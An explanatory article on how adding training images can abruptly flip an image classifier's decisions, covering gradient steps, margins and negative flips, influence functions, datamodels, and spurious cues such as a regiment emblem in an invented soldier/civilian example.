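# Why adding training images can abruptly change what an image classifier decides

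## How an image classifier depends on its training images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Photo libraries use classifiers to sort pictures, and social media companies use them to filter uploads. To build one, developers collect pictures with known labels, called training images, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit those labels. They use this method because there is no obvious way to write rules by hand for recognising a cat, as Li, Adeli and colleagues point out in the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (2026).

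The finished classifier's decisions therefore depend heavily on the training images. When developers add more images and train again, some decisions change. Many of these changes are intended, but others affect pictures that have little to do with the new images. For example, the new version may give a wrong label to an unchanged photograph that the old version labelled correctly.

### From pixels to scores

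A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each described by three whole numbers between 0 and 255. A picture of 800 by 600 pixels is therefore 1,440,000 numbers. The classifier combines these with a second set of numbers, called weights, to produce a score for each label on its list. Li and colleagues write this as f(x, W), where x is the picture and W is the weights. The classifier uses the same weights for every picture.

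The simplest version is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. In the lecture's toy example the picture has only four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, plus a constant of 1.1, so the cat score is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

The labels "dog" and "ship" have weights of their own, and the classifier computes their scores in the same way.

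A neural network chains many such steps together, with a simple nonlinear operation between them, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. By the last layer before the scores, the network has turned the pixel values into a list of features, which are numbers that rise when some visual pattern is present. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), a paper on biases in image data, notes that each score is then a linear function of these features. The end of a deep network therefore works like the four-pixel toy, with features in place of pixels. If one feature responds to stripes and has a large positive weight for "zebra", stripes will raise the zebra score of any picture that contains them, including one of a deckchair.

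A further step picks the label with the highest score. Course notes from Duke University treat this step as separate from the network, which outputs only scores. This separation is useful because scores can change by tiny amounts, while any change in the label is a switch to a different class.

### Training and the shared weights

Training usually starts from random weights, so the first scores are meaningless. Improving them requires a measure of error, called the loss. In an example from Li and colleagues, a picture of a cat receives the scores 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.13 for "cat", 0.87 for "car" and almost zero for "frog". The loss on this picture is the negative logarithm of the probability of the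 correct label, −log(0.13), or 2.04. It would be zero if "cat" had a probability of one. Training reduces the average of this loss over all the training images.

It does so in gradient steps. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A step moves all the weights a short distance in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

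The factor η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over a large training set is slow, so each step approximates the gradient from a small batch of images, commonly 32, 64 or 128, according to the course slides of Maji and Gan (2026). Training repeats the step many times with different batches.

Every step changes weights that all pictures share, so the procedure cannot store a correction for one picture alone. In the four-pixel example, suppose a step moves the second cat weight from −0.5 to −0.4. The cat score of the picture above rises by 23.1, from −96.8 to −73.7. The cat score of any other picture with a value of 100 in its second pixel also rises, by 10, whatever that picture shows.

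A nearest-neighbour classifier, which Li and colleagues present in the same lecture, stores all the training images and gives each new picture the label of the most similar one. Adding an image can therefore change the decision only on pictures for which the added image is now the closest match. In a neural network, an added image can also change decisions on other pictures, because the network retains the image only through its effect on weights that it uses to classify every picture.

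Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, use the word "influence" for the effect of training examples on a model, most often the effect of one example on one prediction. They warn that adding or removing a single example can drastically change a model's behaviour. Their simplest illustration is a straight line fitted to points by least squares, where one point far from the rest can tilt the whole line. The same parameters determine the line's prediction at every point, so changing them to fit one point also changes the predictions for the others. The same principle applies to an image network, though one ordinary photograph will seldom have such a dramatic effect on a network trained on many thousands of pictures.

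Training limits these side effects, but only for images in the training set. If a step on one batch worsens the scores of other training images, the average loss rises, and later steps on those images adjust the weights to correct them. A photograph that a user uploads after training contributes no loss during training, so no step directly corrects its scores.

### Margins and flips

The following example and its numbers are invented. An organisation runs a classifier that labels people in photographs as "soldier" or "civilian". Its developers trained it on 20,000 pictures. They then add 200 new pictures of soldiers from one regiment, all correctly labelled "soldier" and all showing the regiment's round emblem on the sleeve, and produce an updated version.

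Among the photographs that the classifier has to label is one of a bus driver, who wears a jacket with a round company badge. The old version gives it a score of 2.3 for "civilian" and 2.0 for "soldier". The margin of a picture is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels, a definition that Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, also use. A positive margin means a correct decision and a negative margin a wrong one. The bus driver's margin is 0.3. (The cat in the Stanford lecture has a margin of 3.2 − 5.1 = −1.9, and the classifier would label it a car.)

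After the update, the bus driver's scores are 2.2 for "civilian" and 2.4 for "soldier". The margin has dropped by half a point, to −0.2, and the softmax probability of "civilian" has fallen from 0.57 to 0.45. This modest shift changes the label from "civilian" to "soldier". If the same update lowered the margin for a picture of an office worker from 6.0 to 5.5, the probability of "civilian" would fall only from 0.998 to 0.996, and the label would still be "civilian".

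The change is abrupt because the classifier's last step is to choose the label with the highest score. A user who sees only labels will notice nothing while the correct label's margin shrinks from 6 to 0.1 over several updates, and will then see a sudden failure when the margin falls by another 0.2 and a different label scores highest. Ricci and colleagues observe that small margins leave correct predictions exposed to slight shifts in the boundary between labels. They study updates that add new labels, which crowd the old ones and narrow the margins between them, but the arithmetic at the boundary is the same when the labels stay fixed and only the number of images increases.

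A flip occurs when two versions of a classifier give the same image different labels. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a flip positive if the new version corrects the old one's mistake, and negative if the new version mislabels an image the old one got right. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) applies this distinction to a new model trained on more data than the old one, and sorts every test image into one of four outcomes: both versions right, both wrong, a positive flip or a negative flip. When there are more than two labels, "both wrong" can also include flips from one wrong label to another.

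Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many individual decisions an update changes. Suppose that the old version of the soldier classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 test photographs and the new version makes 80. The update may have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or it may have corrected 60 and introduced 40. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92% in both cases. Yan and colleagues describe how the second case feels to the owner of a photo collection after a software upgrade. The new software makes fewer mistakes overall, but each new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backwards.

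### Two ways of adding images

Developers can train a classifier on new images in two ways. Retraining starts from new random weights and uses the old and new images together. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and takes further gradient steps on the new images.

Retraining is common despite the computation it requires. *Continual Learning* (2023), a paper on the practical uses of models that keep learning, reports that many industrial users periodically train from scratch when new data arrive, although the new data are usually far fewer than the old, and describes this as wasteful. In *Step Out and Seek Around*, Shen, Yin and colleagues (2024) see the same waste in applications such as autonomous driving, where data keep arriving, and they advocate starting from saved weights.

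Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, use the term "warm start" for training that begins from existing weights, as fine-tuning does, but uses the whole enlarged data set, as retraining does. Their example is a social media site where users upload images and text all day. The site could start from yesterday's weights and train on all its data, most of which is the same as the day before.

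The possible causes of a changed decision depend on whether the developers retrain the soldier classifier or fine-tune it. If they retrain it, all 20,000 old pictures still count in the loss on every pass through the data. But the random starting weights may also be new, so the old and new versions can differ for reasons unrelated to the 200 pictures. Fine-tuning removes that source of difference because the new version starts from the old version's weights. However, the old pictures no longer count in the loss unless the developers mix them back in. Without them, the training steps that fit the regiment's photographs can undo earlier steps without any penalty in the loss.

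### Local and non-local change

One would expect an added training image to most affect predictions for similar images. He and Su (2019) formalise this expectation in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*. They call a classifier locally elastic if a gradient step on one image changes the prediction for another a lot when the two are similar and only a little when they are not. They count an Egyptian cat and a Persian cat as similar, and a German shepherd and a trailer truck as dissimilar. They hypothesise that neural networks are locally elastic and linear classifiers are not. In a linear classifier, as in the four-pixel toy example, a step on one image can shift the score of a very different one.

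If He and Su are right, a single training step typically has only a small effect on unrelated pictures. But an update consists of many steps, and their effects can add up. For a picture of a bus driver with a margin of 0.3, a small total change would be enough to alter the classifier's decision.

Comparing pixels is not enough to define how similar two images are. Moving the camera can change nearly every pixel in a picture of a cat, though the cat is the same. Classifiers are useful because they can give both pictures the same label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) discusses this as non-local generalisation, in which a network can correctly label an object seen from a new viewpoint even when no training image is close to it in pixel values. The paper also made famous the opposite effect, that a barely visible change to an image can change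 its label.

For this reason, it is better to distinguish local from non-local change by what the pictures depict. A change is local if it affects images with content similar to the added ones, such as other photographs of soldiers from the same regiment, and non-local if it affects images with different content, such as the bus driver at the wheel or a farmer in overalls with no badge. The bus driver's picture shares one detail with the new photographs, the round patch of cloth. The farmer's picture shares none that a person would pick out, though it may still activate some of the same features inside the network.

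### Core features and spurious cues

Researchers call details like the round patch spurious. *Spuriosity Rankings* defines a core feature as a visual pattern that is part of the object, like the fur of an otter. A spurious feature, or spurious cue, is a pattern that the object can appear without and that may appear in pictures of other things. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) uses nearly the same definition but adds that spurious attributes tend to occur together with the object. If a background or a watermark appears with a label often enough in the training images, giving it weight can lower the loss on those images, whether or not it has anything to do with the label.

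A spurious cue can be harmless as long as the core features determine the decision. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) acknowledges that spurious features are hard to define properly and focuses on the harmful ones, where the cue alone is enough to trigger the label. For example, bird feeders often appear in photographs of hummingbirds, so a classifier may wrongly label a feeder "hummingbird" when no bird is present. Two labels can also share a cue. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, and if they appear more often with one of the two in the training images, they will bias the classifier toward that label.

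Soldiers are harder to fit into this scheme than otters, because a person is a soldier by serving in an armed force, and a photograph cannot show that. A complete uniform with military equipment comes closest to a core feature, but an actor can wear one too. The emblem is further from being a core feature, because soldiers of other regiments do not wear it and a civilian can buy a jacket that has it. It therefore counts as a spurious cue here, even though all 200 new pictures have correct labels. Real emblems and marks raise the same difficulty.

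Before the update, the classifier labelled a soldier of the new regiment a civilian. The new version labels the same picture "soldier", a local positive flip that seems to be exactly what the developers wanted. The new label may depend on the uniform, in which case the classifier has learned something about soldiers that will hold for the next photograph. It may also depend on the emblem alone, in which case the weight that corrected this label also causes the bus driver to be labelled a soldier. The soldier's label is correct in both cases, so its correctness doesn't show which feature the classifier used.

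A changed decision after adding data is learning to the extent that it follows from features that bear on the label. It is a side effect to the extent that it follows from a cue such as the emblem, from the disturbance of shared weights, or from chance in training. Developers can't distinguish these causes just by comparing the labels before and after the update. They would have to test the new version on the same photograph with the emblem edited out, and find out what a version trained without the 200 pictures would decide about the original. They would also have to repeat the training with the same pictures to see whether the bus driver's label changes every time.

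## How one training image affects the classification of another

A gradient step on one training image also changes the scores of other images, because their scores depend on the same weights. A short calculation shows how large these changes are and which images are affected most.

### The effect of one gradient step

The calculation is simplest for a classifier with two labels and a single score s, where a positive score means "soldier" and a negative score means "civilian". This s is the soldier score minus the civilian score, so the margin of a civilian's picture is −s. The probability of "soldier" is

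p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

which is softmax for the case of two labels. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

Each training image x has a target y, which is 1 for a soldier and 0 for a civilian. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and it changes at the rate p − y as the score rises. The error on x is y − p. For a picture of a soldier, the error is 0.5 if the classifier is undecided and almost 0 if the classifier is confident and right.

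Now write g(x) for the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score of x would rise if each weight grew. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is −(y − p) × g(x). The step goes in the opposite direction:

change in weights = η × (y − p) × g(x)

A second picture x' has its own gradient g(x'). To find how its score changes, multiply the change in each weight by the matching entry of g(x') and add up the results. This sum of products is called a dot product, written g(x)·g(x'), and the result is

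change in the score of x' = η × (y − p) × g(x)·g(x')

The second picture enters this formula only through the dot product. If the dot product is positive, a step on a soldier's picture raises the soldier score of x'. If it is zero, the score does not change, and if it is negative, the score falls. The formula is exact when the score is a linear function of the weights. In a deep network, the gradients change as the weights change, so the formula holds only for small steps.

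With more labels, each label has its own error, which is 1 − p for the correct label and −p for each of the others. The cat picture from the Stanford lecture had probabilities of 0.13 for "cat" and 0.87 for "car". If only the last layer of the network is learning, the learning rate is 0.1, and the features of a second picture have a dot product of 2 with those of the cat, then one step on the cat raises the second picture's cat score by 0.1 × 0.87 × 2, or about 0.17, and lowers its car score by the same amount. If the second picture shows a car, the margin of its car score over its cat score shrinks by about 0.35.

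### A flip after three added images

The soldier classifier can be simplified to two invented features. The first, "equipment", is positive when a picture contains military equipment and negative when it contains objects typical of civilian life. The second, "emblem", is 1 if the picture contains a round emblem and 0 if not. The old version's weights are (2, 0), so it ignores the emblem. A civilian whose picture has the features (−0.3, 1) scores 2 × (−0.3) + 0 × 1 = −0.6, so the classifier correctly labels him "civilian".

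The developers now take gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.5 on new pictures of soldiers. These are portraits without visible equipment, so their features are (0, 1). The gradient of the score is the list of features, and its dot product with the civilian's features is 0 × (−0.3) + 1 × 1 = 1.

| Added image | Its score before the step | Error | Emblem weight after the step | Civilian's score after the step |
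|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| Third | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.66 | +0.06 |

When the third image is added, the classifier labels the civilian a "soldier". The equipment weight is still 2, and the score of anyone without an emblem stays the same because their dot product with the new images is zero. The two versions of the classifier would therefore give identical results on a test set of people without emblems.

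An added image also has less effect on other images when the old version already classifies it with little error. Suppose that the added soldiers carry full equipment as well as the emblem, so that their features are (1, 1). The old version already gives them a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so the error is only 0.12. The first such picture moves the civilian's score by 0.04, compared with 0.25 for a bare portrait, and it takes about 35 of them to flip his label. However, developers often add images because the old version fails on them, and those images have large errors.

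### Similar features and similar appearance

If the civilian is standing in a bakery and the new soldiers in a desert, almost every pixel differs, but the dot product of the classifier's features for the pictures is still 1 because they share the emblem. Two pictures that look alike to a person can have a dot product near zero if their features have little in common.

In a deep network, the dot product includes a term for every weight and is called the neural tangent kernel, where "kernel" means a measure of similarity. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, compute it at the trained weights rather than the random starting weights so that it reflects the features the trained network uses. The same added image can therefore affect different pictures in two classifiers that were trained differently.

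Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compared a classifier that used raw pixels with one that used learned features. They trained both to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. The first was a support vector machine. The second was Inception v3, a large pretrained image network, and they trained only its last layer. For a test image of a fish that both classifiers labelled correctly, they estimated how much each training image had helped or harmed that decision.

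In the pixel-based classifier, training images far from the test picture in pixel values had almost no effect. Among the nearby ones, images of fish mostly helped the classification and images of dogs mostly hurt it. In the Inception network, the effects were much less related to pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were of dogs.

Training on a picture of a dog can raise the fish score of a test picture of a fish. If "fish" is the label with target 1, the error on the dog is negative. If the dog's gradient also points away from that of the test fish, their dot product is negative too. The step formula multiplies the error by the dot product, so the fish score rises. A correctly labeled training image can also make a model less sure about another image with the same label. When Koh and Liang trained a simpler model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, many training images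 of a 7 made the model less sure that a test image of a 7 was a 7.

The helpful dogs are exceptions to He and Su's hypothesis of local elasticity, at least if a person judges the similarity.

### Influence functions

The step formula describes the effect of a single training step, which later steps on other images can reverse. It is therefore more useful to compare two finished classifiers, one trained with a given image and one without it. The direct method is to remove the image and train again, which is called leave-one-out retraining. Doing this for every image in a set of 20,000 would take 20,000 training runs.

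Influence functions estimate the difference from the finished classifier alone. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks. Let z be a training image with its label, z' a test image with its label, L the loss on a single image, and n the number of training images. Give z a small extra weight ε in the average training loss and let training settle at the new minimum. As ε grows from zero, the loss on z' changes at the rate

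I(z, z') = −∇L(z')ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The rightmost factor, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the loss on the training image. It contains the error on z, and training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, is large in directions where moving the weights raises the loss on the other training images only slightly. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) is the resulting shift in the weights per unit of ε, and multiplying it by ∇L(z')ᵀ gives the change in the loss on the test image. Replacing H⁻¹ with the learning rate gives the change in the test loss from a single gradient step on z.

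Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that a positive I(z, z') means more weight on z raises the loss on z', so the training image harms that decision, while a negative value means it helps. Each training image has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so removing z (the leave-one-out case) amounts to setting ε to −1/n, which changes the loss on z' by about −I(z, z')/n. Adding a new image amounts to setting ε to +1/n, although Koh and Liang tested only removal.

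Because of the Hessian, the same error shifts the weight of a rare feature, such as the emblem, more than that of a common one. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 old pictures show some round patch, and that each contributes about 0.2 to the curvature of the loss in the direction of the emblem weight. The average curvature over the whole set is then 200 × 0.2 / 20,000 = 0.002. If the two features don't otherwise interact, a new soldier picture with an error of 0.5 shifts the emblem weight by 0.5 / (20,000 × 0.002), or 0.0125. If 2,000 old pictures had shown a patch, the shift would be a tenth of that. If none had, the curvature would be zero, so the formula would not apply and the old data would not constrain the emblem weight.

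Koh and Liang showed this effect in real hospital records. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children, of whom 3 had returned. When they removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had, the model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these test children, the influence scores of the 4 remaining training children were each 30 to 40 times as large as the next patient's. These few records had so much influence because almost no others shared the "child" feature. For the same reason, it takes only a few pictures of soldiers to change the emblem weight.

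### How few images it can take

In another experiment with the dog and fish network, Koh and Liang altered training images too slightly for a person to see and left the labels unchanged. Before the alterations, the network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 57% of those 591 images, altering one of the 1,800 training images and retraining was enough to flip the network's decision. Altering 2 training images was enough for 77%, and altering 10 was enough for all but one image.

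These figures come from 591 separate attacks, each with its own altered training set, so they do not mean that 10 images ruined the classifier as a whole. But one alteration could affect several test images. In one trial, changing one training image flipped the classifier's decision on 16 of 30 pictures of the same dog, taken in various poses and places.

The alterations moved the images by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about as much as that average distance when measured in the network's last feature layer. Developers who add ordinary photographs do not choose them to flip the classification of a particular picture, so these rates are far higher than one should expect from a normal update. The experiment also used a small training set and trained only the last layer, and Koh and Liang expected such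 attacks to become harder as training sets grow. It still shows that a handful of correctly labelled images can change an image network's decision, even when a person would notice nothing unusual in them.

### Datamodels and data support

Another method takes more computation because it measures influence by training networks. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did this in *Datamodels* with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a new random half of the training set, and recorded each network's margin on every test image. Each network took about 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor and reached about 90% accuracy.

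For each test image they then fitted a linear formula, the datamodel, to predict the margin from the list of training images used:

predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the training images present

The formula has one weight per training image, and its only input is whether each image was in the training set. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most weak ones to zero, which keeps the formula from fitting noise.

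This simple formula is surprisingly accurate, given the complexity of training a network. On new random halves, the correlation between the predicted margin and the true margin, averaged over 100 networks, was above 0.99. The datamodels also predicted the effect of removing a specific group of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, which is a harder task. The correlation there was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite photographs.

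Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to estimate the data support of a decision: the smallest set of training images whose removal makes retrained networks misclassify the test image on average. Trying every possible set is out of the question. They instead used the weights to pick promising sets, trained a few networks without them, and estimated the size at which the average margin would reach zero. For 300 randomly chosen test images, the results were:

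- About half of the decisions rested on 250 training images or fewer. The paper's introduction says fewer than 200, or 0.4% of the training set.
- About a fifth rested on fewer than 40 images, or 0.08%.

The true supports may be smaller still, because the search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set. Retraining without the chosen set caused the error for more than 90% of the 300 images.

Changing labels had a stronger effect than removing images. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, mislabelling 35 training images chosen for that test image was enough to change its classification. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger signal from mislabelling. Consistently mislabelling images takes away evidence for the correct label, as removing them does, but also adds evidence for a wrong one.

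The training images with the largest weights, positive or negative, looked like the test image. The strongest single effects in these networks were therefore local, which fits He and Su's hypothesis better than the helpful dogs do. But a datamodel may miss a non-local flip caused by many weak effects together. The 200 added pictures lowered the bus driver's margin by an average of only 0.0025 each. Weights that small are hard to distinguish from zero, and the fitting penalty tends to remove them.

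### Removing, mislabelling and adding

Developers who update a classifier add images, whereas most of these experiments removed or mislabelled them. But the order doesn't matter when comparing a training set that has 250 particular images with one that lacks them. If the smaller set is the old version, the data support is a group of added images that corrects a mistake. The CIFAR-10 results therefore show that, on average over retraining runs, adding well under 1% more images can flip a decision.

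In the data-support experiment, however, the support consists of images that help the correct label, so adding them produces a positive flip. The negative flips that worry the owner of the soldier classifier come from images with negative weights, which lower the margin. Ilyas and colleagues also removed groups of these images, and the datamodels accurately predicted the effects. But their headline figures on brittleness do not include how many test images such groups would flip.

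In an example from text classification, adding one training item causes a negative flip. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would reverse a given decision. The model classified one test item, a favourable film review that mentioned sex and drugs, as negative. Removing a single training text, an unfavourable review of another film that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have corrected this. Seen in reverse, adding the unfavourable review to the training set causes the model to misjudge the favourable one, with the shared words playing the same role as the emblem.

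Yang and colleagues used only logistic regression, where training has a single minimum, so chance does not affect the result. With word counts as features, they found a set of training examples that flipped the decision on retraining for 78% of test items in film reviews and 11% in essay grading. Some of these sets were small even where the model was confident, so a decision far from the decision boundary may not rest on many examples.

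Mislabelling is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary additions. Mislabelling a training image is equivalent to removing it and adding a copy with a wrong label, whereas the 200 regiment pictures all have correct labels. The researchers also chose the images in all these experiments to fit the test item. Datamodels are further limited because they assign weights only to images that were in the pool when the networks were trained, so a photograph added later has no weight. The developers could guess its effect from similar images, or they could train many more networks on a pool that includes it.

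### Where influence estimates fail

Influence functions estimate how one training image affects the classification of another without retraining the network, but the formula makes assumptions that deep networks violate. It assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the training loss and that this loss is convex, or bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. It also treats the change in the data as very small.

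Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small network with 2,616 weights that had not reached a minimum, they reported a correlation of 0.86. In the network test, however, they retrained from the existing weights after removing each image. Developers who retrain from new random weights face a larger difference between versions, which this test did not measure.

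Later tests were less favourable. According to a summary in *IMU* (2025), Basu and colleagues found that the estimates' accuracy depends on a network's depth, width and architecture and on the regularisation used in training, and concluded that the estimates are often brittle. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) credits Feldman and Zhang with finding that errors can appear even in single-layer networks.

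Part of the explanation is that, in a deep network, the formula estimates something closer to a small adjustment of the existing classifier than to retraining. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes work by Bae and colleagues showing that the estimate approximates the effect of starting from the finished network and raising the loss on the removed example, while keeping the weights and the other predictions close to where they were. Two large sources of error are that the formula assumes the new version starts from the old version's final weights, and that real training stops before it reaches a minimum.

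Retraining results also vary by chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that this variation hides the effect of leaving out one example unless the results are averaged over many training runs.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed this noise by fixing the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Their method works backwards through the whole training run to compute exactly how the final loss on a test image responds to the weight given to each training image. It uses the actual training steps instead of the Hessian at the end of training.

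Researchers tested a method for predicting how removing training images changes a network's losses. They removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and compared the predicted losses with those of networks retrained without these images. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. This suggests that much of the earlier methods' error came from approximating influence poorly, and that influence can be a good predictor in deep networks when the change in the data is small. The predictions were worse when 20% of the images were removed, as one would expect from a linear estimate applied to a larger change.

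For each test image, the method takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the network once. That is manageable for one photograph of a bus driver, but the total is very large for a million users' photographs. The method also needs a smooth training procedure, in which small changes in the weights of the data produce steady changes in the result, and many standard procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom present the method as suitable for both removing and adding data, but their experiments cover only removal.

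### Groups of images

Scores that are accurate for single images can still be misleading for a group. Most methods add up the individual scores, and Tailor and colleagues point out that such sums leave out interactions between training images and overcount near-duplicates. In the two-feature example, the first portrait raises the emblem weight by 0.25, so a simple sum predicts a rise of 50 for 200 identical portraits. The actual rise after one step on each is about 4.6, because the error shrinks as the classifier learns to rely on the emblem.

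The leave-one-out question has the opposite fault here. By the end of those 200 steps, the error on each portrait is only about 0.01. If the developers leave out one portrait, the other 199 keep the emblem weight almost where it was, and the civilian is still classified as a "soldier". Each portrait then appears harmless on its own, and the developers must remove the whole group to find out that it caused the flip.

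### Tests on language models

Two studies from 2026 tested influence estimates on language models, where training sets are much larger. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training examples with high scores are the ones that matter. They trained one model on the full training set and another without any of the sentences they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern, then kept the test items that only the first model got right. For each item, they checked whether the ten training sentences with the highest scores contained the pattern.

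Results varied widely for their largest training set, which had 5.6 billion words or word pieces. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the pattern. For sentences with words like "himself", the best influence method reached 30%, while a keyword search reached 100%. For facts, such as which city is the capital of a country, the best result was 35%. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact named only one of the two things it connects, for example Paris without France.

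Sindlinger and colleagues compared three versions of the influence formula. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. It leaves out the Hessian, so it uses little more than the dot product from the single-step formula. This dot product correctly describes the effect of one step, but it is poor at identifying which examples account for the finished model's behaviour. The study used small models and a single training run for each condition, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. Many of the sentences that lacked the exact pattern were still related to it, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". A high score can therefore reflect a shared feature other than the one the researcher had in mind.

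Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influence scores help change a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned four language models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often each declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used the scores to select the 2.5% of training examples that should most encourage this behaviour and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. They then deleted these examples or doubled their weight, and retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

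Doubling an example's weight is much like adding a second copy of it, so this is one of the few direct tests of adding examples. The effects were unstable, and some were the opposite of what was predicted. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples worked much better. The models declined more often or less often, as intended, and the shifts were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote randomly chosen examples. The scores were therefore useful for finding examples that matter, but not reliable for predicting the effect of removing or repeating them. Replacing an example's answer changed the model more than deleting the example did, as with the mislabelled images on CIFAR-10.

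## Why insignia, uniforms and other marks become cues

Training on the regiment's 200 photographs could strengthen any feature active in them, whether it responds to a rifle, a patch of sand or the emblem on the sleeve. Emblems and similar marks are more likely to become cues because they look much the same in each photograph, are easy to detect and correlate with the label.

An emblem's consistent appearance matters because the effects of training steps add up. If the emblem feature has the value 1 in all 200 pictures, every step pushes its weight in the same direction. A feature for posture might have the value 1 in 120 pictures and −1 in the other 80. If the errors are equal on all the pictures, most of the pushes on the posture weight cancel, and their total is a fifth of the emblem's. Once the emblem has reduced the errors, later steps strengthen other features less.

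### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature, and it includes whatever makes the model use the feature more than its predictivity justifies. In their experiments, a shortcut is a feature that is more available but less predictive than the core feature. Elsewhere, "shortcut" means much the same as "spurious cue".

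To vary the two properties independently, they generated artificial data with two labels and two features, both encoded in a list of 100 numbers. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the numbers, in some tests to 64 times that of the core feature. They measured how much more each trained network relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no excess reliance.

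When both features were 90% predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This bias toward the more available feature grew with the number of layers, and linear models showed relatively little of it.

A mathematical analysis in the same paper, based on the neural tangent kernel, gives a rule for wide networks with two layers. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the distance, in standard deviations, between each label's average and the midpoint between the two labels. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and a predictivity of 60% to a μ of 0.25. The network can therefore be more sensitive to a cue that is right only 60% of the time than to a core feature that is right 90% of the time, if the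 cue is a little over five times as available. The derivation uses several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colour of each shape carried one feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The more closely background and label were correlated in training, the more often the network mislabelled birds whose background didn't match their type, and this effect was much greater than for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising these birds.

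An emblem on a sleeve may still be a strong cue, even though it covers far fewer pixels than a uniform or a desert. Hermann and colleagues found that a feature's availability depends not only on its size but also on how much computation it takes to recover, and a fixed design in strong colours probably takes little. Availability may also be hard to separate in practice from how well a feature predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which measures availability differently, reports higher availability for shortcuts that correlate more strongly with the true label.

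### Simple features can displace better ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. They count a feature as simpler if a classifier using only that feature needs fewer straight pieces in the boundary between two labels. For example, one threshold on whiteness separates most swans from most bears but misclassifies polar bears. Separating them by shape is more accurate but needs a more complicated boundary.

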